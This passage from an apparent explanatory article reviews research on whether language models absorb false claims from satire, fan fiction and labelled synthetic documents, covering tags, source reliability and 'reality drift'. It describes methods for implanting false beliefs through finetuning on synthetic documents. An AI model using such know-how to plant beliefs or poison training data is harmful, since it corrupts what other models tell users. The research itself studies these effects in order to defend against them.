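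The researchers then trained very small models on sequences of two facts, which were either both correct or both filled in at random. If a share ρ of the sequences is correct, knowing which kind it is reading saves the model, in the limit of many possible answers,

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second fact. That is one bit when half the sequences are correct, but only 0.08 when 99 percent are. The models memorised the individual facts quickly and learned to separate true from false much later.

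Satire groups false statements under a heading that labels them as satire, so learning what the heading means can help a model predict the rest of the page. But the model may still repeat the page's claims when it answers ordinary questions. These experiments also define "true" as the answer that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If most of what a model has read about Orrevik's lighthouse is the joke about its sale, a truth detector built this way would classify the sale as true.

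Logically, a label works much like the word "not", and models handle even that word unreliably. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71 percent of cases. For instance, a model may answer "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked inside six open-weight models for the cause of errors on negated prompts. They used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…" and the same prompt without "not", and compared the probabilities of two possible answers. The models chose correctly on 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50. Still, adding "not" shifted the probabilities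 in the right direction in at least 95 percent of the pairs. But components late in the network raised the probability of words that usually go with "amphibian", such as "frog". Switching off the late attention steps, which carry information from earlier words, raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69 percent.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar gap between what models represent and what they answer. It used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and measured how well true statements could be distinguished from false ones, using d′. A d′ of 0 means they are indistinguishable, a negative value means the order is reversed, and the maximum here was 4.54. Probes trained on the negated statements themselves reached the maximum in all six base models (models that had only been pretrained), so the information was present in every model.

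A probe trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", instead sorted the negated statements the wrong way round in the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two openly documented model families (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). This general truth direction tracked whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". The models' own answers were also poor (0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus), but Laubrock did not test whether each answer followed the direction.

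Finetuning on example conversations fixed the answers, raising their scores to 3.36 and 4.54, and the plain-statement probe then sorted the negated statements correctly. This may be because OLMo 2's finetuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false. Not every base model has this problem. Those of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the negated statements perfectly.

If remembered labels work the same way, a model could store "Orrevik", "lighthouse" and "satire" together but answer based only on the association between Orrevik and the lighthouse. Later training might then teach it to use the label. But in all of these tests, the "not" was in the prompt, a few words from the claim. Someone who asks a chatbot about Orrevik doesn't supply the label, so the model has to recall the label before using it.

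How well a model separates truth from plausibility can also change during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo 3 and Apertus from different points in training. They showed each version obviously true and obviously false statements, labeled as such, and then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, the models switched back and forth between judging what is true and judging what *sounds* true, while their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable.

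Such swings can be abrupt. On a related test, in which a tempting number pattern suggests a different answer from the correct sum, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and almost 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which one the model uses. A model in a shallow phase would have particular trouble with the joke's unpaid parking fine, because it sounds true. Out-of-context learning also varied between saved versions, so an experiment on labels that uses one version of one model could give an unrepresentative result.

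### Repetition, distance and narrow training

One alternative to the loss account is that repetition overwhelms the label. Slocum and colleagues' models were trained on thousands of documents about a single claim. If so, a model trained on only a few labelled copies should still identify them as jokes. The toy model instead predicts that fewer copies would weaken the claim both with and without the label, but leave the split between w and v unchanged. Testing this would require varying the number of *labelled* documents and asking the model both about the claim and about where it came from.

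Repetition also cannot be the whole explanation, because the warning appeared as often as the claim. Varied wording may matter more. The short warning was the same sentence every time, whereas the claim appeared in thousands of different sentences. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, chatbot descriptions had no effect out of context when the wording never changed, and a warning might fail for the same reason. If so, warnings worded in many different ways should work better.

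Distance may also be a cause, because the warning was at the top of a document of about 500 tokens and may have been only weakly connected to a claim near the end. The toy model can represent this with labelled log-odds of w + xv, where x is how strongly the model represents the label when it reaches the claim. If the log-odds start at −4 and the model trains only on labelled satire, its belief in the claim without the label ends at 92 percent when x is ½ and 8 percent when x is 2. A closer or more conspicuous label should therefore help a great deal.

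There is little evidence so far that models lose the label because it is too far from the claim or too easy to miss. More conspicuous warnings did no better in Slocum and colleagues' tests, and neither did a warning that identified the false parts. A language model can also draw directly on any earlier word in its input, so a gap of 500 tokens is not much of an obstacle to reading the label. Still, a warning that is conspicuous to a person may have only a weak effect on the part of the network that stores the claim. Putting the label inside every sentence that states the claim would test the effect of distance better than making the heading more conspicuous.

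Finally, the experiments may be too narrow to represent ordinary training. When every document concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by making that subject more likely in every context. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this by removing the constant shift that finetuning had added to the models' activations. The models then predicted the finetuning documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the shift was a form of overfitting.

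If narrowness also caused the false beliefs, mixing in unrelated text should remove both the shift and the belief. In the same study, adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents reduced the traces considerably, and adding two web texts for every synthetic document nearly eliminated them. Belief in the false claims fell noticeably in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Narrow training on a harmless subject also does not seem, by itself, to weaken a model's distinction between true and false. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, training on flight-booking conversations left the gap between true and false statements unchanged at 0.88. Narrowness therefore better explains why a model keeps bringing up an implanted subject than why it believes the claim.

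Slocum and colleagues' precautions against unprompted mentions, the tag and the ordinary web texts, support this distinction. When they kept the tag but removed the web texts, the model raised the subject more often. The web texts had shown the model what untagged documents are usually about, so it could learn from the tag when to talk about cakes. But random web pages contain little about the right oven temperature for a cake, so they did little to teach the model to confine the false temperature to tagged documents. In the toy model, only unlabelled documents about the claim itself can teach that. Developers could add such documents on purpose, but for Orrevik they would first have to find or write an accurate account of who owns the lighthouse.

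## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Even if no accurate text about Tamsin Orrevik's lighthouse exists, presidents and film stars are the subject of plenty of satire and accurate reporting. A model might learn from those cases that text headed "satire" is a poor predictor of the rest of its training data, and then learn less from the item about Orrevik.

Ordinary training can teach a model to trust some sources more than others, in the sense that it learns more from them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first demonstrated this effect in 2023 and call it implicit meta-learning. Training changes how strongly the model later learns from differently marked texts, even though nobody programs the change and the loss function stays the same. The effect was small and depended on what the marks had accompanied earlier in training.

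### Two random tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings as aliases. The training set contained questions with answers, such as "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen", and definitions, such as "Define xyz Cleopatra", which states that xyz stands for Cleopatra. Questions and definitions were separate documents, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

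The researchers replaced the word "Define" with one of two tags, each a meaningless string of six characters. They trained the model in two stages.

1. In the first stage, 1,000 people had definitions with a reliable tag, and the answers about each alias fitted the person named. Another 1,000 had definitions with an unreliable tag, and the answers never fitted. The model might read that abc is Socrates, for example, and also that abc lived in the UK.
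2. In the second stage, the model read only definitions, for new aliases and new people, about 320 with each tag. There were no questions, so the tag was the only hint about whether to use a definition.

Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The training loss was nearly identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them about equally well. The only difference was how much the model used them when it answered questions. The researchers describe the differences as "small but significant" and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, using new aliases and tags each time.

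The design resembles Orrevik's situation. The model reads both jokes and facts about famous people, as in the first stage, but it may read only the joke about Orrevik, as in the second. If "satire" works like the unreliable tag, text about other people makes the model somewhat less likely to absorb the joke's claims about her.

But the first stage also shows that this protection can be weak. The model did slightly worse on held-out questions about aliases with a false definition than on those about aliases with no definition. It had therefore absorbed some of the false definitions, even though every definition with that tag was false and five training answers about each alias contradicted its definition. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt instead, the model learned to ignore the unreliable ones.

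### What changes the size of the effect

The tags in the main experiment were always right or always wrong. In a variation, the researchers made the reliable tag correct for only a fraction α of its aliases, and the unreliable tag wrong for the same fraction. At α = 0.5, when the tags carry no information, the model treated them the same. The gap grew as α rose. At α = 0.95, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one, so the tag outweighed the answers the model had seen about that alias. A trusted source's rare mistakes could therefore do more damage. If a respected newspaper repeated the lighthouse joke as fact, its good record would help the model absorb it.

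Word order made a large difference too. The standard order was tag, alias, person. When the person came before the alias, the researchers found no implicit meta-learning on direct questions about who the alias was, partly because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came last, they again found none on those questions, and only a weaker effect on the ordinary questions. A language model reads from left to right, so when it learns to predict a claim, it has not yet seen a label that comes later. If the same holds for web text, a disclaimer at the foot of a satirical article will have less effect than one at the top.

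Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and increased with size, partly because the task requires the model to know facts such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect shrank as the researchers increased the batch size, the number of examples the training algorithm averages over before each weight update. It nearly vanished when one batch held the whole dataset, but by then the model was doing worse at everything. It is hard to say what this implies for pretraining, where each batch has a very large number of examples but is a tiny fraction of the full dataset.

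The effect does not require language or pretraining. A very small model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version of it, and so did an image classifier if it had seen at least 50 pairs of aliases and meanings.

In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some definitions a tag that the model had never seen. Unexpectedly, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one on the question "What is the name of xyz?" They could not explain this, and when they trained on both stages at once, the model again did better with the reliable tag. For satire, the more important comparison is between an unreliable tag and an unknown one, and the model did worse with the unreliable tag, as one would hope. But some of that drop may have nothing to do with reliability, since the model also did worse with the reliable tag than with the unknown one.

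### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which are compatible. The first concerns gradients. The gradient of a text is the direction in weight space in which the loss on that text rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If a model takes one small step of size η on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

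Δ(question loss) ≈ −η (g_definition · g_question)

where the g's are the two gradients. When the gradients point in similar directions, the product is large and positive, and training on the definition also improves the answer. When they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting any better at the question.

After the first stage, before the model had been trained on any second-stage text, the researchers measured these gradients for the second-stage definitions. The gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those for their questions than the gradients for definitions with the unreliable tag were. In the toy model, every step on labelled satire raised the general expectation w and the label's own effect v equally. With gradient alignment, the label itself could influence how much of the change goes into w.

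It is less clear why the first stage produces this alignment. The researchers suspect that training in small batches favours weights that different examples would change in similar ways, which would explain the batch-size result, but they do not consider the question settled. One of their three measures, the squared distance between gradients, showed either no difference or a difference in the opposite direction, probably because the gradients for reliable definitions were also longer.

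The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different places in its weights and learn to retrieve mainly from the place that holds the reliable ones. It would then store new definitions with the same tags in the same two places.

The researchers tested a version of this by training probes to recover the tag on the alias's definition from the model's activations while it answered a question. With the standard word order, the probes failed. So the model seems to have learned less from the definition in the first place, and probably does not recall that it came from a bad source and then discount it. In Orrevik's case, a label could weaken the joke's effect on the model without the model remembering the label. The model might then correctly deny that she sold the lighthouse but be unable to say that satirists had claimed she did.

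*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same behaviour as a kind of inference, in which the model adopts a hypothesis about a source's reliability because it explains the rest of the training data. This is a reasonable summary of what the model does, but it does not identify a mechanism.

### Agreement with the rest of the data

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues ran an experiment with sources that look more like real ones. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots, in which "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of them, the training set also had descriptions without a source, which agreed with one of the two. The model then had to name the task each of the other 20 chatbots does, having seen only the two conflicting reports.

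When TechNews had been right about all 40, the model gave TechNews's version 98 percent of the time. It did so 100 percent of the time when TechNews had been right nine times in ten, and 92 percent when it had been right three times in four. When both sources had been right equally often, the figure was 60 percent, fairly close to chance. These results are much clearer than the "small but significant" differences above, but the task was easier because the model only had to repeat a description. Early attempts to make it *act* on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

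Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, asked whether models already have such preferences from pretraining. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts (birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer). One set appeared in five biographies in one style, and the other in five biographies in another style. After finetuning Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, they checked which version of each fact the model rated as more probable. A score of 50 percent means no preference.

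| Preferred style | Other style | Share of facts where the preferred style won |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

The models showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports, or between social media and novels. The preference for newspapers over novels held when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it does not come from matching their style. In Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

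So pretraining on ordinary text teaches a model something about which kinds of writing to learn from. But the advantage is modest, since the model still favored the novel's version more than a third of the time when a newspaper-style biography contradicted it. The "novels" were biographies rewritten with phrases like "Once upon a time", so they are only a rough stand-in for fan fiction.

Li and colleagues think the preference comes from consistency, meaning that the model learns which features of a text predict agreement with the rest of the data. To test this, they put invented newspaper names at the start of the biographies and added neutral biographies that supported one newspaper or the other. The model showed almost no preference when both newspapers had equal support. When the supporting texts were split nine to one, it favoured the newspaper with more support, even on people for whom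 there was no supporting text. The preference took about ten passes through the data to develop fully. It also formed when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000, so the model can learn a rule about sources as well as a fixed word.

The same procedure could undo the preference for newspapers that the model had learned in pretraining. That preference disappeared when neutral biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally often, and it reversed when nine in ten supported the novels. When the researchers moved the source name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. This fits the word-order results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

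A source can also be worth learning from simply because its facts recur. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on a mixture in which seven-eighths of the text was junk: biographies of so many invented people that most appeared once or not at all. The remaining eighth described people who each appeared 100 times. The junk cut the useful knowledge a model stored for its size by up to a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2, and with 300 appearances per person there was no loss.

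Nobody told the model what the token meant. The junk in this experiment didn't help predict anything else, but it wasn't false. Marking the junk instead of the useful text also worked, though the researchers doubt this is practical because real junk comes from many different websites.

### Why credible names made no difference

These results suggest that a model should learn a false claim faster when the claim is attributed to a famous university. Slocum and colleagues tested this by having Claude rewrite their finished synthetic documents in four ways, with as few changes as possible. In one version, Claude replaced every fictional person and institution with a well-known and credible one. In another, it replaced them with believable fictional ones. In the third, it removed all names and signs of authority, and in the fourth, it replaced technical language with everyday words.

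The first three versions produced the same level of belief. The version rewritten in everyday language lowered belief on some tests, mostly on one that presents the model with a highly technical account of the claim. That rewrite also made many documents more generic, so the drop may have little to do with authority.

The credibility test lacked the conditions that produced the earlier experiments' effects, so its result contradicts them less than it seems to. In the finetuning data, all the documents for a claim agreed, whatever their source, so a famous institution's name did not predict anything. The model knew the famous names from pretraining, but the test compared them with unknown names or no name, rather than with names that had a bad record. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model did not discount text merely because it had never seen the tag before. A fairer comparison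 would attribute the same claim to a well-known source of hoaxes.

The amount of text matters as well. Berglund and colleagues, and Li and colleagues in the comparisons above, gave models two competing accounts, so even a slight preference for one could decide the answer. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents, with no competing account in the finetuning data. If a model learns a little less from a less credible document, thousands more documents can make up the difference.

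The warnings that failed to stop models from absorbing plausible claims may have had a similar problem. They were easy to understand, but few pretraining texts would have carried them, so the models had little chance to learn that claims under such warnings don't match other text and to give those claims less weight.

In a small experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags, so the model knew their meaning from pretraining but had no experience of them as tags. Their meaning alone had some effect, as the model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly who an alias was. There was no such advantage on questions that required the model to use that information, such as which country the person had lived in.

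### Does the word "satire" predict anything?

A label such as "satire" or "fan fiction" can steer learning only if it comes before the claims and has helped predict something about such claims in earlier text. In web text, satire about a president probably partly meets the second condition, because thousands of news reports cover the same person.

But those reports rarely contradict the jokes as directly as the answers in the experiments contradicted the false definitions. Satire also contains many true claims, so the label resembles a tag with α well below 1. And the word "satire" appears in reviews, obituaries and literary histories whose claims are accurate.

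Comparing satire to the data in the junk-data experiment gives more reason for hope. Most jokes appear on only one page, so a model could learn that the details of satire are not worth storing, even if no text contradicts them. Popular jokes are an exception, because learning one helps the model predict its other copies.

Fan fiction is a weaker case because most of it is about invented characters, whom encyclopedias and reviews describe in much the same way. A story in which Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street, for example, agrees with the reference works. So a text labeled fan fiction may agree with other sources about as often as it disagrees, and a model could learn very little from the label about stories with real people in them.

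Fiction that agrees with itself causes a further problem. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. The measure was the share of probability on the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

The sum includes every false solution that the error-making program could have produced, so a model that only copies the frequencies in its data scores 50 percent. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59 percent. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5 and 48.8 percent. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50 percent to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Models did favor true solutions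 over those that followed one false rule of a different kind, for reasons that remain unclear.

The training text had no labels, and arithmetic is very different from gossip, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, a dozen unrelated jokes about Orrevik would partly cancel out, while a dozen versions of the lighthouse story would reinforce each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a related worry about their own effect, that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make a source look reliable just because they are widespread and consistent.

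Models can identify fan fiction as a poor source of facts. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) put documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the prompt, each with a web address and in the style of a particular source. In one example, an encyclopedia gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story on fanfiction.net recalls it as $9.5 billion. The prompt also included an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. When the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model still repeated its claim more than 35 percent of the time, and most did so nearly always. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest in mid-2025.

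The models did much better when a reliable document in the same prompt contradicted the unreliable one. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) likewise reports that models consistently favour the more credible source when two sources in a prompt conflict, although the preferences they state when asked directly often differ from those their answers show. Both studies tested prompts rather than training, but they suggest that what a model has learned about sources affects its answers most when the prompt contains two conflicting accounts.

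During training, a text's style can slightly affect how well a model learns its facts, even when no other text contradicts them. Li and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 on biographies in one style at a time, with no conflicting facts. The model learned facts from novel-style biographies, but it learned facts from newspaper-style and scientific-style ones faster and ended up answering more questions about them correctly.

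## How do models keep the fiction they have already read apart from fact?

One objection to the worry about satire and fan fiction is that language models are trained on an enormous amount of fiction and still describe Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, as invented. If training routinely kept a text's claims but lost the label marking them as fiction, chatbots would describe Hogwarts as a real school.

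The objection holds for Hogwarts. Ordinary models tell famous fictional things from real ones almost without error when researchers ask them directly. The objection is much weaker for somebody like Tamsin Orrevik. Nearly everything a model reads about Hogwarts is fiction or commentary on fiction, so it only has to remember that the name is fictional. Orrevik is real, so the model would have to remember which statements about her came from a joke.

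### How much fiction models read

Most large training sets draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that typical training sets contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens and that Common Crawl probably contains more than 100 trillion. Developers usually add other collections, often including books. OpenAI trained the first GPT model on about 7,000 novels, according to Roland and So's *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026). For GPT-3, two sets of books each made up 8 percent of the training mix, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Roland and So also cite a 2023 count by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

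There is also a great deal of fan fiction. Archive of Our Own, a fan-run site, held more than 9.7 million works when data was collected for *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction* (2022). *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open 800-gigabyte training set, estimates that fans have put hundreds of gigabytes of stories online. The training set excludes these stories only because other text was easier to obtain, and a general web crawl can still pick up some of them.

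None of these figures separates out satire or stories about real people. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) sampled millions of three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, to map where narrative occurs. But narrative includes factual accounts, such as a newspaper report of a burglary, so the map does not show which passages are fiction. Even for books, the genre is often missing from the records. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) found this in a Norwegian collection and filled the gaps with a classifier that told fiction from non-fiction with 98 percent accuracy.

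### How a text can lose its label

A label can help only if it reaches the model along with the claim, and several ordinary steps in preparing web text can separate the two. How many labels each step removes is an open question, so what follows is an inference from how the steps work.

First, software extracts the main text of a web page from its HTML, the code that also holds the site's menus, banners and layout. *Dolma* (2024) explains that anyone who wants the original HTML has to look it up in Common Crawl using the document's identifier. If a satirical site prints the word "satire" only in its banner or on its "about" page, the extracted article may contain no label. Labels can also be separated from text when files are sorted. The fan fiction study converted stories from HTML to plain text and put them in folders named after their age ratings. This suited the study's purpose, but a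 model trained on the text alone would never see the folder names.

Next, software splits long documents into pieces, because models train on sequences of limited length. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) uses 9,948 stories from Archive of Our Own, each between 2,000 and 10,000 words. At roughly four tokens to three words, a 10,000-word story comes to about 13,300 tokens. If a model trains on sequences of 4,096 tokens, a note at the top saying "real people, invented events" appears only in the first piece, and more than two-thirds of the story is in later pieces. Longer sequences reduce this problem. Splitting should seldom affect satirical news items, which are short.

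The label on a parody account is even easier to lose. If a dataset keeps the posts but drops the account names, perhaps to protect privacy, "Yes, I sold the lighthouse" reads like a confession from an unnamed person. People also remove labels before any software does. Somebody who copies the joke about Orrevik into a forum may leave out the heading because everyone there already knows it's a joke.

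Novels lose labels in the same ways, and a passage from the middle of a Harry Potter book contains no statement that the book is a novel. Models still correctly identify Hogwarts as fictional, so other information must make up for the missing labels. Two good candidates are the way fiction is written and the many other texts that describe Hogwarts as fictional.

### Clues in the writing itself

Roland and So tested what a model learns from novels by training two versions of BERT, a 2018 model from Google that predicts hidden words in a text. One version was trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On novels that neither version had seen, including novels in the training raised the share of hidden words predicted correctly from 54 to 66 percent. On unseen Wikipedia articles, it lowered the share from 65 to 63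 percent.

The change varied by word. Even on Wikipedia, the version trained on novels was better at pronouns such as "you" and "she", words common in dialogue such as "what" and "say", and "could" and "would". It was worse at proper names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind. This may be partly because it was trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text. When the researchers had each version generate sentences, about half of those from the version trained on novels included dialogue, while the other version's were about elections and chart positions.

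A model can learn the style of fiction without being told the genre, and frequent dialogue and inner thoughts are clues that a passage is fiction even when the label is gone. But BERT is small and old, and predicting hidden words well does not require determining whether a story is true.

Real person fiction departs from this pattern in its use of names. Roland and So draw on the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher, who argues that a character's name in a novel seems to refer to a particular individual but actually refers to a type of person. Novels, in Gallagher's phrase, are about "nobody in particular". Fan fiction about Orrevik is written in the style of a novel but names a particular person, so the clues conflict. Satirical news gives the model even fewer clues that it is fiction, because it imitates a newspaper. The slight preference for newspaper-style text that Li and colleagues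 found would then make the model more likely to take the joke as fact.

### "Is it real or fictional?"

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, devised a test of whether a model can tell real things from unreal ones. They give it a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compare the probabilities of the two possible next words. In the simplified version that Sutradhar and Roger used, the score for a thing *e* is

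p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

and the model's overall score is

separation = average p(e) for real things − average p(e) for unreal things

A separation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model cannot tell the two groups apart. Some of the unreal things come from famous fiction, like Hogwarts or Darth Vader. Sutradhar and Roger made up the others, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, so the model cannot have read about them. They paired each unreal thing with a real one of the same type (orrenite with olivine, Hogwarts with Eton College), with 24 pairs in each set.

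As mentioned earlier, training on one false claim weakens this ability. The averages over their 25 models show where the damage is.

| Unreal things | Model | "Real" for real things | "Real" for unreal things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | After one false fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Newly made up | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
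| Newly made up | After one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The original model does very well, as the objection would predict. After training, it still recognises real things and most famous fiction, but gives a made-up mineral or river about a one-in-three chance of being real. If models recognised fiction by a general sense of what sounds invented, their recognition of famous fiction and of made-up things should have declined about equally. The results fit better with two separate habits: associating Hogwarts with a novel, and treating unfamiliar names as fictional by default. Thousands of confident documents about something untrue weaken the second habit far more than the first.

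Nutter and colleagues call the loss of separation "reality drift", and they found more of it than Sutradhar and Roger did. They trained models on documents about an invented AI company and the behaviour of its assistant. The probability that Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 percent. For the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3 to 53 percent. The documents had nothing to do with either. The two studies used different models and documents, so it is hard to say why Nutter and colleagues found so much more drift for famous fiction.

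Some of this drift comes from how it was measured. "Real" and "fictional" are often both unlikely next words, and in four of the seven question wordings the original Qwen model typically gave the two a combined probability of less than 5 percent. When the trained Qwen models wrote out answers and another model judged them, 30 percent of the answers treated famous fiction as real, compared with 53 percent on the probability measure. For made-up things the two measures nearly agreed, at 58 and 60 percent. Chatbot users see written answers, so the drift they encounter is smaller than the probabilities suggest for famous fiction such as Harry Potter, but about as large for unknown names.

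The high scores before training are partly due to how the questions and test items were chosen. Nutter and colleagues tried fifteen question wordings and kept the seven that separated real from unreal things by more than 50 percentage points in both of their main models. They also dropped five things that one original model had misjudged, four of which were made up. This selection is sensible for measuring a later decline, but it guarantees a good starting score. One rejected wording, which asked whether something is "from fiction, or from the real world", gave a separation of only about 5 points, though this may reflect trouble with the form of the answer rather than with the facts.

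Linear probes of the same models gave less clear results. Before any training on the invented company, probes in Qwen3-14B rated real things 76 percent likely to be real and made-up things 45 percent, a much narrower gap than in the model's answers. After training, the rating for made-up things rose only to 50 percent, but the rating for real things fell to 60 percent, even though the models' answers had stayed just as confident about real things.

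### Does the damage happen in ordinary training?

Ordinary training on fiction probably does not cause as much reality drift as the experiments above found, because the timing of the documents makes a large difference. In those experiments, the models read the false documents after they had finished training as chat assistants. Nutter and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-14B that read the documents first, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, and then learned to be an assistant from 200,000 examples. Its rating of made-up things was only 5 percentage points above that of a control model, which had read web text instead of the documents.

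That order is much closer to how commercial models are trained on satire, so it partly supports the objection. But the same model gave the invented company and its assistant a 94 to 95 percent chance of being real, compared with 53 percent in the control. It had absorbed the falsehood in its training documents, though it could still tell real things from invented ones in general nearly as well as before. A model can therefore score well on Hogwarts and the Ondari River and still hold a false belief about something else.

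The researchers propose a shortcut, called grafting, that gives part of the same benefit. They train the model as it was before assistant training, then add the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. In the main experiments, grafting avoided 68 to 78 percent of the drift on made-up things and implanted the belief in the invented company about as firmly.

Putting the same kind of tag that Slocum and colleagues used in front of the documents also limited the damage. With the tag, the average rating of famous fiction was 26 percent instead of 52, and that of made-up things was 28 percent instead of 59. But the tag also weakened the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach. In the toy model's terms, the tag let training make part of the change somewhere other than in the general expectation *w*.

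Sutradhar and Roger tried a more informative marker, a tag before each document that stated the document's fact. They trained a single model this way on documents about 1,025 facts, most of them false. Its separation for made-up things was 0.842, compared with 0.620 for models that had each been trained on just one false fact without such a tag. Because the claim was already in the prompt, training had less need to store it in the weights. The training mixture also included ordinary conversations that helped preserve the original model's behaviour, so the tag may not account for all of the improvement. The effect was also fragile. In trial runs with higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, the model treated the false facts as true even without the tag. These tags presented the facts as true, so the results show that a model can tie a claim to a marker, but not that the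 word "satire" would have this effect.

### What models do with invented statements

A model can be wrong about more than whether something exists. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn the details of invented events. They had GPT-4o write about 100 such events in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained several Llama and Gemma models further on a mix of 5 percent these documents and 95 percent ordinary web text. Afterward, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the events, all of them questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the source.

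Accuracy rose after training on the documents, and more so in larger models, but not after training on the web text alone. Structured lists of the invented facts raised accuracy least, even though the models had almost memorised them. This matches the earlier findings about varied wording. So when a page looks like any other web page, the fact that its content is untrue does not by itself stop models from absorbing it.

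Only part of the accuracy gain comes from learning what the documents say. The models also improved, though slightly less, on questions about invented events whose documents the researchers had held back. They may have learned what kind of answer these stories tend to have, or the events may have overlapped more than intended. Like the quiz about Sherlock Holmes, the questions are also ambiguous, because a model that picks the right option may have learned the event as fact or only as part of a story.

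Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how invented statements affect a model's judgment of true ones in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They put 100 statements into the prompt and asked 21 open models whether a true statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", was true, false or neither. In one condition, the 100 statements came from well-known fiction, including "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". In another, they were about places the researchers made up, such as Norminsk in Jamoates.

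With the famous fiction in the prompt, the median model stopped accepting 27 percent of the true city statements it had accepted before. With the made-up places, it stopped accepting 51 or 53 percent, depending on how the researchers built the names. When the fictional statements were all correct within their stories, it stopped accepting 17 percent. A similar gap appeared for word definitions.

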